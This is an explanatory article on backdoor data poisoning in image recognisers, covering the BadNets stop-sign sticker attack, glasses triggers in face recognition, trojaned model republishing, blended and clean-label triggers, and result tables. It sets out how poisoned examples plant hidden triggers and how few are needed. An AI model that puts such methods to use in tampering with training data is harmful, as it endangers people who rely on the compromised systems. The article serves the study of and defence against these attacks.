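# Backdoor data poisoning as a stress test: BadNets and the road-sign sticker attack

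## What is a backdoor in an image-recognition system?

A backdoor in an image-recognition system, sometimes called a trojan, is a hidden rule in the trained model that changes the system's answer whenever a secret pattern or object appears in the picture. The system works as its owner expects on ordinary pictures. The best-known example is in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which describes a road-sign recogniser that reads a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign. The paper calls a neural network with a backdoor a BadNet.

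The term "backdoor" comes from software security, and *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) explains the comparison. A programmer who wants secret access to a computer system hides code in it that accepts a password only he knows, while everyone else sees a normal login screen. A neural network's behaviour comes from millions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, so an attacker has no comparable place to hide a line of code. He has to get the secret rule into those numbers, usually by tampering with the examples from which the network learns.

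### How a recogniser learns, and how its owner checks it

A classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. In mathematical terms it is a function $F_\Theta$ that turns the pixel values $x$ into a list of probabilities, one for each label, and the label with the highest probability is the answer. The symbol $\Theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, its weights. To set them, the trainer collects images $x_i$ with correct labels $z_i$ and chooses a loss $\mathcal{L}$, a measure that is large when the network's output is far from the right label. Training is the search for the weights that make the total loss as small as possible:

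$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i),\, z_i\big)$$

Nobody can solve this exactly for a network of useful size, so training algorithms find a good approximation by making many small adjustments to the weights. The formula does not depend on whether the labels are correct. If some of the training pictures show stop signs with yellow notes on them and are labeled "speed limit", the network must reproduce those labels as well as the correct ones to reach a low total loss.

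A network could also reach a low loss by memorising its training pictures, so the owner keeps some labelled images out of training (the validation set) and measures what share of them the finished network classifies correctly. This share is a fair estimate of the network's accuracy on new images of the same kind, but it doesn't measure accuracy on other kinds of images. A validation set of ordinary street photographs contains no stop signs with the attacker's sticker, so even a perfect score doesn't show how the network will classify a sign that has one.

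A camera on a moving car captures whole street scenes in which a sign may fill only a small part of the image, so a classifier alone is not enough. A detector first finds regions that might contain an object, then identifies what is in each. The BadNets road-sign work used a detector called Faster R-CNN, whose three parts Gu, Liu and colleagues describe in the 2019 journal version of the paper. One network extracts visual features from the whole image, another uses them to propose boxes that may contain a sign, and the last classifies each box as a type of sign or as containing no sign.

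The difference between classifiers and detectors matters for any attack with stickers. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, point out that detectors place their boxes imprecisely, so the sign's position and size within the box vary. A pattern that fools a classifier on neatly cropped pictures may fail when the cropping is sloppy. They add that an attack on a road-sign classifier is of no particular interest in itself, because no application consists of naming signs that someone has already cropped.

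### The attack on one stop sign

Suppose an attacker wants cars to drive past a stop sign, and so wants their image-recognition model to label the sign "speed limit" whenever it has a yellow sticky note on it. The note is the trigger, which activates the backdoor, and "speed limit" is the target label, the wrong answer the attacker wants. Two measurements describe how well the attack works. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of test images with the trigger that the model gives the target label.

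Suppose a tester has 200 photographs of stop signs and the model labels 180 of them correctly. Its clean accuracy on stop signs is 90%. The tester then adds the yellow note to all 200, and the model labels 186 of them "speed limit", so the attack success rate is 93%. Labelling a photograph "warning sign" is still a mistake, and perhaps a dangerous one, but it does not count towards the attack success rate. Chen and colleagues, who used a pair of glasses as the trigger in face recognition, also measured the success rate with a different pair. An attacker wants only the chosen pair to trigger the backdoor, so that rate should be zero.

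Gu and colleagues put the attacker's aims into two formal conditions. They imagine a user who receives a finished network and accepts it only if its accuracy $\mathcal{A}$ on the user's validation set reaches some threshold $a^*$. The threshold may come from experience, from a simpler model that the user trained in-house, or from a contract. Write $\Theta^{adv}$ for the attacker's weights and $\Theta^*$ for the weights that honest training would have produced. The acceptance condition is

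$$\mathcal{A}\big(F_{\Theta^{adv}},\, D_{valid}\big) \ge a^*$$

For the trigger condition, let $\mathcal{P}(x)$ equal 1 if the image has the secret property (here, a yellow note on the sign) and 0 if it does not, and let $l(x)$ be the label the attacker wants for that image. Then, for every $x$ with $\mathcal{P}(x)=1$,

$$\arg\max F_{\Theta^{adv}}(x) = l(x) \ne \arg\max F_{\Theta^*}(x)$$

In words, the backdoored network gives the attacker's answer, $l(x)$, on every image with the trigger, and an honestly trained network would have answered differently. For the stop sign, $l(x)$ is always "speed limit", but the notation also allows a different wrong answer for each kind of sign. Gu and colleagues also include attacks where any wrong answer will do. Experimenters don't require the attack to work on every image with the trigger. Chen and colleagues, for example, require only a high probability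 of success, such as 90%.

A backdoor is hard to notice because the network must still pass the user's test on validation images. The attacker never sees those images, but he hardly needs to, since a network that has properly learned to recognize ordinary signs will pass a test made up of them.

### Three ways in

How much an attacker can do depends on which part of the process he controls. Gu and colleagues first consider an attacker who does the training. Training a large network can take weeks on many graphics processors, and people who don't own the hardware rent it. Two days before the 2017 deadline of NIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, demand had pushed the price of an Amazon machine with 16 such processors to its maximum of $144 an hour. Someone who outsources training sends a cloud provider the training data and the architecture, meaning the number, size and type of the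 layers, and gets weights back. A dishonest provider can add pictures with labels of his choosing, change the settings of the learning algorithm, or write the weights directly. But he cannot alter the architecture, because the user specified it and would notice, and he cannot see the validation set. In *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) consider an attacker with similar powers, a vendor who sells ready-made networks.

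Other users rely on transfer learning, in which they download an already trained network and adapt it to their own task, often by keeping the early layers and retraining only the last few. An attacker who published the original network fully controls that network but not the retraining, which uses the user's own clean pictures. The attack therefore has more requirements, which Gu and colleagues list as follows: the original network must score well on its original task, the adapted network must score well on the new one, and the adapted network must still make errors when the trigger appears.

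The publisher of a backdoored network need not have trained it originally. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, studied an attacker who downloads a clean model, plants a backdoor and republishes it. He has all the weights but none of the training data, which owners who share a model often keep private. To build a substitute training set, he adjusts the pixels of an artificial image until the network confidently assigns it a given label, and repeats this for each label. He then retrains part of the network on copies of these images, some with the trigger added. The attack takes minutes to hours, while the original training may have taken weeks or months.

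The weakest attacker can tamper only with the training data. Chen and colleagues assume that this attacker doesn't know the model's architecture, its weights or anyone else's training pictures, and can add only a few examples. The attacker might be an insider or an intruder in the team that collects and labels images. In their experiments, about 50 poisoned pictures in a training set of about 600,000 gave an attack success rate above 90%. Five were enough for a narrower backdoor that responds only to near-copies of a single photograph. The ratio is striking, but it comes from face recognition, and all 50 poisoned pictures carried the label of one person out of 1,283.

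An attacker in any of these positions can poison the training data, and Gu and colleagues used this method even though their attacker could have done more. An experiment in which the researcher ran the entire training process is still weak evidence of what someone could do by only contributing pictures. It is safer to infer in the other direction, because whoever controls the training can also add the pictures.

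### Two kinds of sticker

In the same year, another group of researchers put stickers on stop signs, and the two attacks are easy to confuse. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) did not tamper with the training. They exploited weaknesses already present in their main target, an honestly trained classifier that recognized 17 kinds of American road sign with 91% accuracy. An input altered at test time to fool an honestly trained model is called an adversarial example.

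They had to compute their stickers. They photographed signs from many distances and angles and under varying light, and added artificial variations such as changes in brightness. A first round of optimisation over the whole face of the sign showed where small changes had the most effect. There they placed a mask, $M$, shaped to look like graffiti, and searched for the colour change $\delta$ inside it that minimises

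$$\lambda \lVert M\cdot\delta\rVert_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

The first term keeps the change small. NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The last term is the loss between the classifier's output and the attacker's chosen label $y^*$, averaged over all the varied photographs $x_i$. $T_i$ turns and shifts the pattern to match the sign in each photograph. Minimising this loss requires knowing the classifier's weights. The researchers then printed the resulting pattern, cut it out and stuck it on the sign.

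With black and white stickers on a real stop sign, the classifier answered "Speed Limit 45" in all of the stationary test images and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour. But Eykholt and colleagues had cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. When they cropped more or less at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the rate fell to about 70% on average. Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same images and videos, and both found the stickered stop signs about as well as plain ones. Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of their method fools YOLO, but fooling a classifier on cropped signs is still weak evidence that an attack will fool a detector.

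If a car's network was trained without tampering, there is no reason to expect the yellow note to have much effect. The computed sticker may well work, provided that the attacker had that network's weights or a close approximation. The note works only if somebody has corrupted the training beforehand, but that attacker can choose the pattern freely, including one that no passer-by would think odd. Gu and colleagues tried a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, and all three worked. In face recognition, earlier researchers had fooled untampered systems with eyeglass frames whose printed pattern they had to compute afresh for each wearer, whereas the backdoor of Chen and colleagues worked for different people wearing the same shop-bought reading glasses.

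The attacker can usually choose any pattern as a backdoor's trigger, but a backdoor does not require this freedom. Liu, Ma and colleagues let the attacker choose the trigger's outline and position, for instance the shape of a logo, then computed the colours inside it to strongly excite particular neurons. Arbitrary logos had hardly worked, because without the original training data they could not teach the network to respond to a logo while preserving its normal behaviour. Their attack is still a backdoor because it depends on changed weights.

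Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "bugs in non-malicious models", and they expect backdoors to remain a threat even if someone finds a defence against adversarial examples. They argue that neural networks are meant to pick out properties of their inputs and treat inputs with those properties specially. This seems right as far as it goes. A defence that makes a network ignore tiny computed changes does not guarantee that it will ignore a bright yellow square it has learned to recognise.

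### Before BadNets

Security researchers distinguished attacks that corrupt a system's training from attacks that manipulate its input well before anyone applied the distinction to road signs. They called the first kind causative and the second exploratory. The early targets were programs that had to learn from data attackers sent them. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, still classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the stage of a system's life at which they happen.

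Polygraph, one of these, learned to recognise internet worms by collecting the byte strings that all captured copies shared. In 2006 Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Paragraph*, showed how a worm's author could scatter strings the worm didn't need through the early copies, so that some ended up in the signature, and then get later copies past the filter by leaving those strings out. By their analysis, a worm that Polygraph could otherwise have stopped at 0.5% of vulnerable machines would reach 33%. Every captured copy was a worm, so all the labels were correct. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, sent the SpamBayes filter spam filled with ordinary English words. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate mail. Controlling about 100 of 10,000 training messages, or 1%, was enough to make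 the filter useless.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a classifier that separates two classes by a boundary. They computed the single most damaging example to add to a training set of 100 handwritten digits, and in the runs they show, it raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. A user who tested the classifier on held-out digits would notice the increase immediately. The attack had no trigger and was not designed to meet the acceptance condition. Geigel (2013) came closer to a BadNet with what he called a neural network Trojan, which a specific input activates. It required modified program code as well as compromised data, and the input released malicious software stored among the weights, whereas a BadNet only gives a wrong label.

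Several groups then introduced the backdoor in its present sense within about half a year. Gu and colleagues posted *BadNets* in August 2017. Liu, Xie and Srivastava followed in October, and Chen and colleagues in December. Liu, Ma and colleagues released a technical report in 2017 and presented the work at a security conference the following February. Two of the groups also photographed physical triggers. Gu's group used a Post-it note on a stop sign, and Chen's group used a pair of glasses on a face.

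## How does poisoned training data plant a backdoor?

Poisoning the training data is the simplest way to plant a backdoor. In principle it takes only an image editor and access to the training set. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as the yellow note, and a target label, such as "speed limit". He copies some randomly chosen pictures of stop signs from the training set, pastes the note into each copy and changes its label from "stop" to "speed limit". He then adds the copies to the training set, and the trainer runs the usual training program on all of it. Gu and colleagues also kept the original pictures in the training set, without the note and with their correct labels.

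This is dirty-label poisoning, because anyone who looks at the copies can see that the labels are wrong. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the poisoning rate as the number of poisoned examples divided by the size of the training set. Published rates are not always comparable, because they can use different denominators. If the attacker copies 100 pictures out of 1,000, the copies are 10% of the original set but 9.1% of the enlarged one. Some researchers count within a single class, which makes a much larger difference. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training pictures in ten equal classes, so 6% of one class is 0.6% of the whole set.

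### Two losses in one network

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, split the total loss into separate terms for the clean examples $D$ and the poisoned examples $P$, with $w$ for the network's weights:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = L(D, w) + \beta\, L(P, w) + \lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily the poisoned examples count. In ordinary training on a poisoned set, $\beta$ is 1 because the training program treats all examples alike. The last term is a regulariser, a penalty on large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strong the penalty is. The example below leaves out the regulariser at first.

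A network can make both losses small by responding to the note, because every picture in $P$ has the note on it and no picture in $D$ does. Making both losses small therefore doesn't require giving the same picture two different labels, which no network can do.

Take a classifier that chooses only between "stop" and "speed limit". For any picture of a stop sign it computes a score $z$ and turns it into a probability $p$ of "speed limit":

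$$z = -4 + s\,t, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $t$ is 1 if the sign has a sticker and 0 if it doesn't, and $s$ is the weight the classifier gives to the sticker. The loss on a picture is the negative natural log of the probability the classifier gives to the picture's training label.

| Picture of a stop sign | Training label | Score | Probability of "speed limit" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
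| No sticker | stop | −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Sticker, weight 0 | speed limit | −4 | 0.02 | 4.02 |
| Sticker, weight 9 | speed limit | 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

With $s = 9$, the sticker raises the probability of "speed limit" from about 0.02 to 0.99. The result for the clean sign stays the same, because $t = 0$ removes $s$ from its score. The derivative of the loss with respect to $s$ is $(p-y)\,t$, where $y$ is 1 if the training label is "speed limit" and 0 if it is "stop". This derivative is always zero for a clean picture, so clean data neither raises nor lowers $s$. For a poisoned picture it starts at about −0.98, close to its largest possible magnitude, so the training algorithm raises $s$.

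Suppose the training set has 95 clean stop signs and five poisoned ones. A classifier that ignored the sticker would have to give all 100 the same answer. Its total loss would be lowest, at about 19.9, if it gave the attacker's label a probability of 0.05. With the sticker's weight $s$ at 9, the total loss is about 1.8. This argument depends on the sticker being absent from clean pictures. If the clean set included stop signs with yellow notes, correctly labelled "stop", each of them would lower $s$.

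Real linear classifiers behave in the same way. Cinà and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 7s from 1s, with a small patch in the lower right corner of the poisoned digits. It had one weight per pixel, and the weights in that corner grew. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, pasted a white square of 3 by 3 pixels into pictures of digits and clothing, then trained three simple classifiers, two of them linear. Poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20% all gave attack success rates between 96.7% and 100%, and clean accuracy on the digits fell by at most 1.2 percentage points. When they put random wrong labels on 20% of the digits without adding a trigger, one linear classifier's accuracy fell by 7 points. Those wrong labels contradicted the correct ones on the same kind of picture, and the classifier had no trigger to tell them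 apart.

A linear classifier cannot learn every backdoor. The sticker changes each class's score by a fixed amount, whatever else is in the picture, so a sticker that pushes all signs towards "speed limit" cannot also turn speed-limit signs into stop signs. This is why Cinà and colleagues had to use a different trigger for each class.

### The handwritten-digit experiments

Before turning to road signs, Gu and colleagues tried poisoning on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images. They used a common network design for this task. It begins with two convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. A filter responds strongly wherever the image resembles its pattern. The first layer has 16 filters and the second has 32, all five by five. Two further layers, with 512 and 10 neurons, combine the responses into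 a probability for each digit. Trained on unpoisoned data, the network classified 99.5% of digits correctly.

One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and the other was a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner is dark in all the clean digit images, so none of them could activate the backdoor by accident.

The user specifies the network's architecture, so the attacker can change only its weights, and it isn't obvious that a network of fixed size has room for a backdoor. If the attacker could choose the architecture, he could run two digit networks side by side, one giving correct labels and the other giving his own, with a third network to detect the trigger and choose between them. The experiment tested whether changing the weights alone could produce the same behaviour.

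In the single-target attack, the network was meant to label one digit as another whenever the trigger was present. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs of different digits. In the all-to-all attack, the trigger was meant to raise every digit's label by one, so that a 3 was labeled as a 4. Gu and colleagues counted errors on triggered images against the attacker's labels, so a low error rate on those images means the attack succeeded.

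| | Error on clean images | Error on triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Honest network | 0.50% | |
| Single-target attack, 90 cases, one-pixel trigger | 0.45–0.67% | at most 0.09% |
| All-to-all attack, average | 0.48% | 0.56% |

All of these networks would pass a user's test on clean digits. In the single-target attacks, the highest error on triggered digits was 0.09%, from the network trained to read 1s as 5s. That is well below the error of a network trained without poisoned data on clean digits, probably because a bright pixel in a dark corner is easier to recognise than a handwritten digit. In the all-to-all attack, the network can't rely on the pixel alone, because it must still recognise the digit to output the next one up. Its error on triggered digits is close to its error on clean ones. A linear classifier also couldn't learn this mapping, so the all-to-all attack is better evidence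 that a network can learn a second set of answers without a change in architecture.

Gu and colleagues also tested training sets in which 10%, 33% and 50% of the images were poisoned. As the share grew, the error on triggered images fell and the error on clean images rose, but the attack already worked at 10%. All of these shares are large, and in some cases the researchers also had to change the step size or the number of images per training step to get training to converge. An attacker who only contributes images cannot change these settings.

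*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) removed most of this doubt by repeating the attack on CIFAR-10 with a standard network and an unmodified training procedure. Poisoning about 75 of the 50,000 training images, or 0.15%, was enough to plant a very effective backdoor. The shares poisoned in the digit experiments are therefore a poor guide to the minimum the method needs.

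To see how the backdoor worked inside the network, Gu and colleagues plotted the first-layer filters after the all-to-all attack. With either trigger, some filters appeared to have become dedicated trigger detectors, like the separate sticker weight in the toy classifier. Later layers could then combine their output with the evidence about the digit. The researchers identified these filters by eye, so the plots are good evidence that detectors formed but weaker evidence that the backdoor depends on them alone. In the road-sign detector, they found no such filters in the first layer, but they did find trigger-detecting neurons in a later one. Some defences try to remove neurons of this kind.

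### What decides whether the network learns the rule

Training on poisoned data does not always produce a working backdoor. To measure how readily a classifier learns one, Cinà and colleagues gradually raised $\beta$, the weight given to the poisoned examples in training, from 0 to 1 and recorded the loss on triggered test images. They call the plot of this loss against $\beta$ a backdoor learning curve. If the curve drops steeply near $\beta = 0$, the classifier learns the backdoor even when the poisoned examples have little weight. The curves fell faster with more poisoned examples, a larger or more visible trigger, or a more flexible classifier.

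The penalty on large weights accounts for much of this, and we can now add it to the toy example. Let $\Omega$ be the sum of the squared weights. The sticker's weight of 9 then adds $81\lambda$ to the total. Without that weight, the five poisoned pictures have a combined loss of about 20, so adding it lowers the total only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.25. With 50 poisoned pictures, the limit would be ten times as high. A larger sticker also reduces the penalty. If it covers nine pixels, each needs a weight of only 1 to add 9 in all, and the penalty falls from $81\lambda$ to $9\lambda$.

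For neural networks, Cinà and colleagues varied flexibility by changing the network's size and the length of training. They used a common image network, ResNet-18, and its larger version, ResNet-50. With 5% of the training pictures poisoned and ten passes through the data, the attack succeeded on 42% of triggered images in ResNet-18 and 72% in ResNet-50. With fifty passes, it succeeded on 53% and 81%. With 15% poisoned, all four figures were between 88% and 95%. At each poisoning rate, the four networks ranked in the same order by clean accuracy as by attack success, so an owner who picked the network with the best validation score would have picked the one with the strongest backdoor.

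An accurate classifier isn't always vulnerable to a backdoor. Cinà and colleagues found settings for simpler classifiers that gave high accuracy on clean data but only a weak backdoor, because the classifier was flexible enough to learn the main task but not the backdoor's additional rule. Fewer settings did this when the trigger was larger or more visible.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated how much stronger a trigger must be when the attacker poisons fewer examples. They used a model simple enough to solve exactly, with two classes of normally distributed data. To backdoor a linear classifier, the attacker needs a trigger whose strength $\alpha$ scales as $\pi^{-1/2}$, where $\pi$ is the poisoned fraction of the class under attack. With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger must be ten times as strong. When the researchers added one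 neuron that squares its input and responds to the direction of the trigger, the required strength scaled only as $\pi^{-1/4}$, so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison would need a trigger about 3.2 times as strong. In both cases, clean accuracy changes by an amount of order $\pi^2$, which is tiny when $\pi$ is small.

The result suggests that the ability to learn new features, which makes neural networks useful, also makes backdoors easier to plant. The exact exponents apply to a single neuron that Seddik and Seddik assumed was aligned with the trigger. When they let training choose the neuron's direction, it reached between 60% and 95% of the best possible alignment. They also trained a full neural network with and without feature learning, and a weaker trigger was enough when the network could learn features.

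A stronger trigger in the training pictures can also work against the attacker. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, kept the test trigger at a fixed strength and varied the one in training. In a ResNet-18 with 5% of its training data poisoned, attack success rose to a peak and then declined as the training trigger got stronger. The toy classifier can show why. If the training sticker is twice as bright, a weight of 4.5 lets it add 9. A test sticker of the original brightness then adds only 4.5, and the probability of "speed limit" is about 0.62 instead of 0.99. This result is compatible with the findings of Cinà and colleagues, who strengthened the trigger in both training and testing.

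The trigger must also survive any changes the trainer makes to the pictures. Many trainers flip and crop them at random so that the network learns to classify pictures correctly despite such changes. Turner and colleagues found that this made a pattern in one corner almost useless as a trigger, but the same pattern in all four corners still worked.

### Fainter triggers

A bright square is easy to spot in a training picture. Chen and colleagues hid the trigger by blending a whole image $k$, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, faintly into each poisoned picture $x$:

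$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)\,x$$

With $\alpha = 0.02$, the cartoon contributes 2% of the value of each pixel. Chen and colleagues added 115 pictures blended at this level to their face-recognition training set. The attack succeeded 37% of the time when they blended the cartoon into test pictures at $\alpha = 0.1$, and 83% at $\alpha = 0.2$. With 577 poisoned pictures, these rates rose to 93% and 99.9%. An attacker who wants a faint trigger in training therefore has to add more pictures or use a more visible trigger later. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed at about 97% in all these runs.

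Their results with a second trigger, an image of random noise, fit what Flynn and colleagues found nine years later. With 1,154 poisoned pictures and a test blend of 0.1, raising the training blend from 0.1 to 0.2 cut the attack success rate from 45% to 14%.

Blending also makes the attack hard to carry out in the physical world, because it changes every pixel, which nobody can do to a face in front of a camera. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by blending in only a pair of sunglasses, faintly in the training pictures and at full strength in the test pictures. Fifty-seven of these training pictures were enough for the attack to work, the same number as with undisguised sunglasses.

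### Correct labels

A dirty-label attack leaves wrong labels in the training set, no matter how faint the trigger is. Turner and colleagues showed that these labels can reveal the attack. They poisoned 100 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 trusted pictures, and used it to find the pictures whose labels least matched its predictions. About 20 of the 300 worst matches were poisoned, and a person looking through those 300 could see that the poisoned pictures were mislabeled.

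In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to pictures that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone. In the road-sign case, the attacker would put yellow notes on speed-limit signs, and anyone checking the labels would find them all correct. This simple version of the attack mostly fails. Turner and colleagues put the trigger on as many as 1,250 of the 5,000 pictures in a class, and the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes.

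Suppose the toy classifier gives a speed-limit sign a score of +4, and so a probability of 0.98 for the correct label. If that sign has a sticker on it, training pushes the sticker's weight upward with a force of only 0.018, compared with 0.982 for a mislabelled stop sign. The push is about 55 times weaker because the speed-limit sign's own features already predict its label.

Turner and colleagues therefore made the pictures harder to recognise before adding the trigger. In one version, they changed the pixels slightly to raise the loss of a separately trained model, as in an adversarial example. In another, they used an image generator to move each picture part of the way towards a different class. They kept the changes small enough for the labels to look right. With the pixel changes, 75 poisoned pictures gave a success rate above 50% for half of the classes, whereas the simple version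 was ineffective with fewer than 300.

They also checked that the network relied on the trigger. During training, its loss on the poisoned pictures was low with the trigger and stayed high without it. When they poisoned every picture of the target class, the network misclassified all clean test pictures of that class.

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a related method. The attacker slightly alters pictures of the target class until the network's internal features for them resemble its features for pictures with the trigger. The trigger then does not need to appear in the training set.

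An attacker who keeps the labels plausible usually needs a second trained model and more poisoned pictures, and often has a lower success rate. *HalluProbe* (2026) still describes clean-label backdoors as generally weaker than dirty-label ones, though harder to notice, but the difference in strength can now be small. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reached a success rate of about 96% on CIFAR-10 with 20 correctly labelled pictures and a faint fixed pattern designed without a second model. The attacker still has to use pictures of the target class, where the trigger must compete with features that already predict the right label.

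## What did the BadNets road-sign experiment show?

After their experiment with digits, Gu and colleagues tried the same poisoning method on photographs of American roads. Signs in these pictures vary in size and angle, and the network has to find each sign before classifying it. When the researchers pasted a sticker onto stop signs in test pictures, the backdoored networks labelled more than 90% of them "speed limit". The researchers also photographed a real stop sign with a note stuck to it, and tested whether a backdoor survives when the network is retrained for Swedish signs.

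### Pictures, detector and stickers

The experiment used a public collection of 8,612 images of American traffic signs, with a label and bounding box for each sign. Gu and colleagues sorted the signs into three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The network only had to name the class, so it could not distinguish a limit of 25 from a limit of 65. A car would need the number, so the experiment doesn't show how fast a car would go after misreading a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

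The experiment used the detector Faster R-CNN, whose feature extractor had five convolutional layers. The part that classified the signs had two layers of 4,096 neurons each, followed by an output layer. As in the digit experiment, the researchers changed only the weights.

BadNets tested three triggers: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. Each was about the size of a Post-it note and was placed near the bottom of the sign. BadNets poisoned each image by digitally pasting in a trigger, using the sign's bounding box to position and scale it, so a distant sign got a smaller sticker. The box coordinates don't record which way a sign is turned, so the sticker faced the camera squarely even when the sign was seen from the side, whereas a real sticker would turn with the sign.

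Gu and colleagues trained two backdoored networks for each trigger. In the single-target attack, they labeled stop signs with the trigger "speed limit". In the random-target attack, they gave any sign with the trigger a random wrong label. They do not give the poisoning rate for either attack, so we cannot tell from the road-sign results how many pictures an attacker would have to add to the training set.

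### Stop signs read as speed limits

In the single-target attack, each of the three triggers worked on more than 90% of stop signs. The first four rows of the table below show clean accuracy and the last shows the attack success rate, all as percentages.

| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
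| Warning signs | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| All signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Stop signs with the trigger, labelled "speed limit" | not given | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

The attack was less reliable on road signs than on the digits, which is unsurprising because a sticker on a distant sign may cover only a few pixels. Gu and colleagues do not break down the 6–10% of cases in which the attack failed. The detector may have classified those signs correctly, misclassified them as warning signs or failed to detect them.

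In the introduction to the journal version, Gu and colleagues write that clean accuracy "drops by less than 1%" in the network that responds to a yellow note. This is true of average accuracy, which fell by 0.7 percentage points. The claim does not extend to all three networks, because the average rose by 0.2 points in the network that responds to a flower sticker but fell by 2.9 points in the one that responds to a bomb sticker.

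Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by 5.4 percentage points when the backdoor trigger was a yellow square, 3.6 when it was a flower and 12.0 when it was a bomb. With the bomb, the error rate on these signs roughly doubled, from 11.7% to 23.7%.

Much of this does not show in the average because the three classes are weighted unequally. Weights of about 30% for stop signs, 23% for speed-limit signs and 47% for warning signs reproduce all four published averages to within a tenth of a point, and are presumably each class's share of the test set. The average would then give the least weight to speed-limit signs, where the damage was greatest, and the most to warning signs, on which all three backdoored networks did slightly better than the honest one.

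Whether a user would notice a problem depends on how she tests. The acceptance condition covers only overall accuracy, so a user who required 85% would accept all three networks. If she also required 85% in each class, she would reject all three because each falls short on speed-limit signs, though she would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

### A second set of results

Much of the damage to speed-limit signs may be due to chance. Gu and colleagues trained one network for each trigger and attack, and networks trained on the same pictures can differ by a few points. A second set of results, which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg give in the public BadNets code repository, helps to check this. These results come from a slightly different implementation and a slightly different split of the pictures into training and test sets.

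| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | 89.1 | 86.8 | 88.6 | 89.0 |
| Speed-limit signs | 83.3 | 82.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Warning signs | 91.8 | 90.5 | 91.3 | 91.4 |
| Stop signs with the trigger, labelled "speed limit" | under 1.5 | 90.9 | 91.9 | 92.1 |

The attack success rates are close to the published ones, but the 12-point drop disappears, and the network with the bomb backdoor now does slightly better on clean speed-limit signs than the honest network. The honest network scores 83.3% on those signs, five points below its score in the paper. If small changes in the set-up can shift an honest network's accuracy by five points, most of the differences in clean accuracy in the first table are too small to attribute confidently to the backdoor. The largest drop in clean accuracy in the second table is 2.3 points, for the yellow-square network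 on stop signs.

The repository also includes a comparison that the paper lacks. Because a sticker covers part of the sign, a network trained on clean data might also mistake a stop sign with a sticker for a speed-limit sign. It did so in fewer than 1.5% of cases, so the poisoning accounts for nearly all of the attack's success rate of 90% or more. These results come from the same researchers and the same collection of pictures, so they are weak evidence of how the attack would work with other data, but they show that its success was not due to one lucky training run.

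Gu and colleagues tested only whether a backdoor could make the detector mislabel a sign, but detectors can also fail in ways that classifiers cannot. *BadDet* (2022) describes backdoors in the detectors Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 in which a trigger makes an object vanish, makes the detector report an object that isn't there, or changes the labels of everything in the picture. For a driver, a stop sign that the detector misses could be as dangerous as one that it mislabels as a speed limit sign.

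### Any answer but the right one

In the random-target attack, the attacker only wants the network to be wrong. Gu and colleagues report this attack for the yellow square. The backdoored network correctly labeled 1.3% of signs with the trigger. The honestly trained network correctly labeled 82.0% of such signs, compared with 90.0% of signs without a sticker. The sticker alone therefore lowered accuracy by 8 points, perhaps because it hid part of the sign, and the backdoor lowered it by about 81 more.

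With three classes, a network that ignored the sign and guessed would be right about a third of the time. To be right only 1.3% of the time, a network has to recognise the sign and then avoid the correct label, as in the all-to-all attack on digits.

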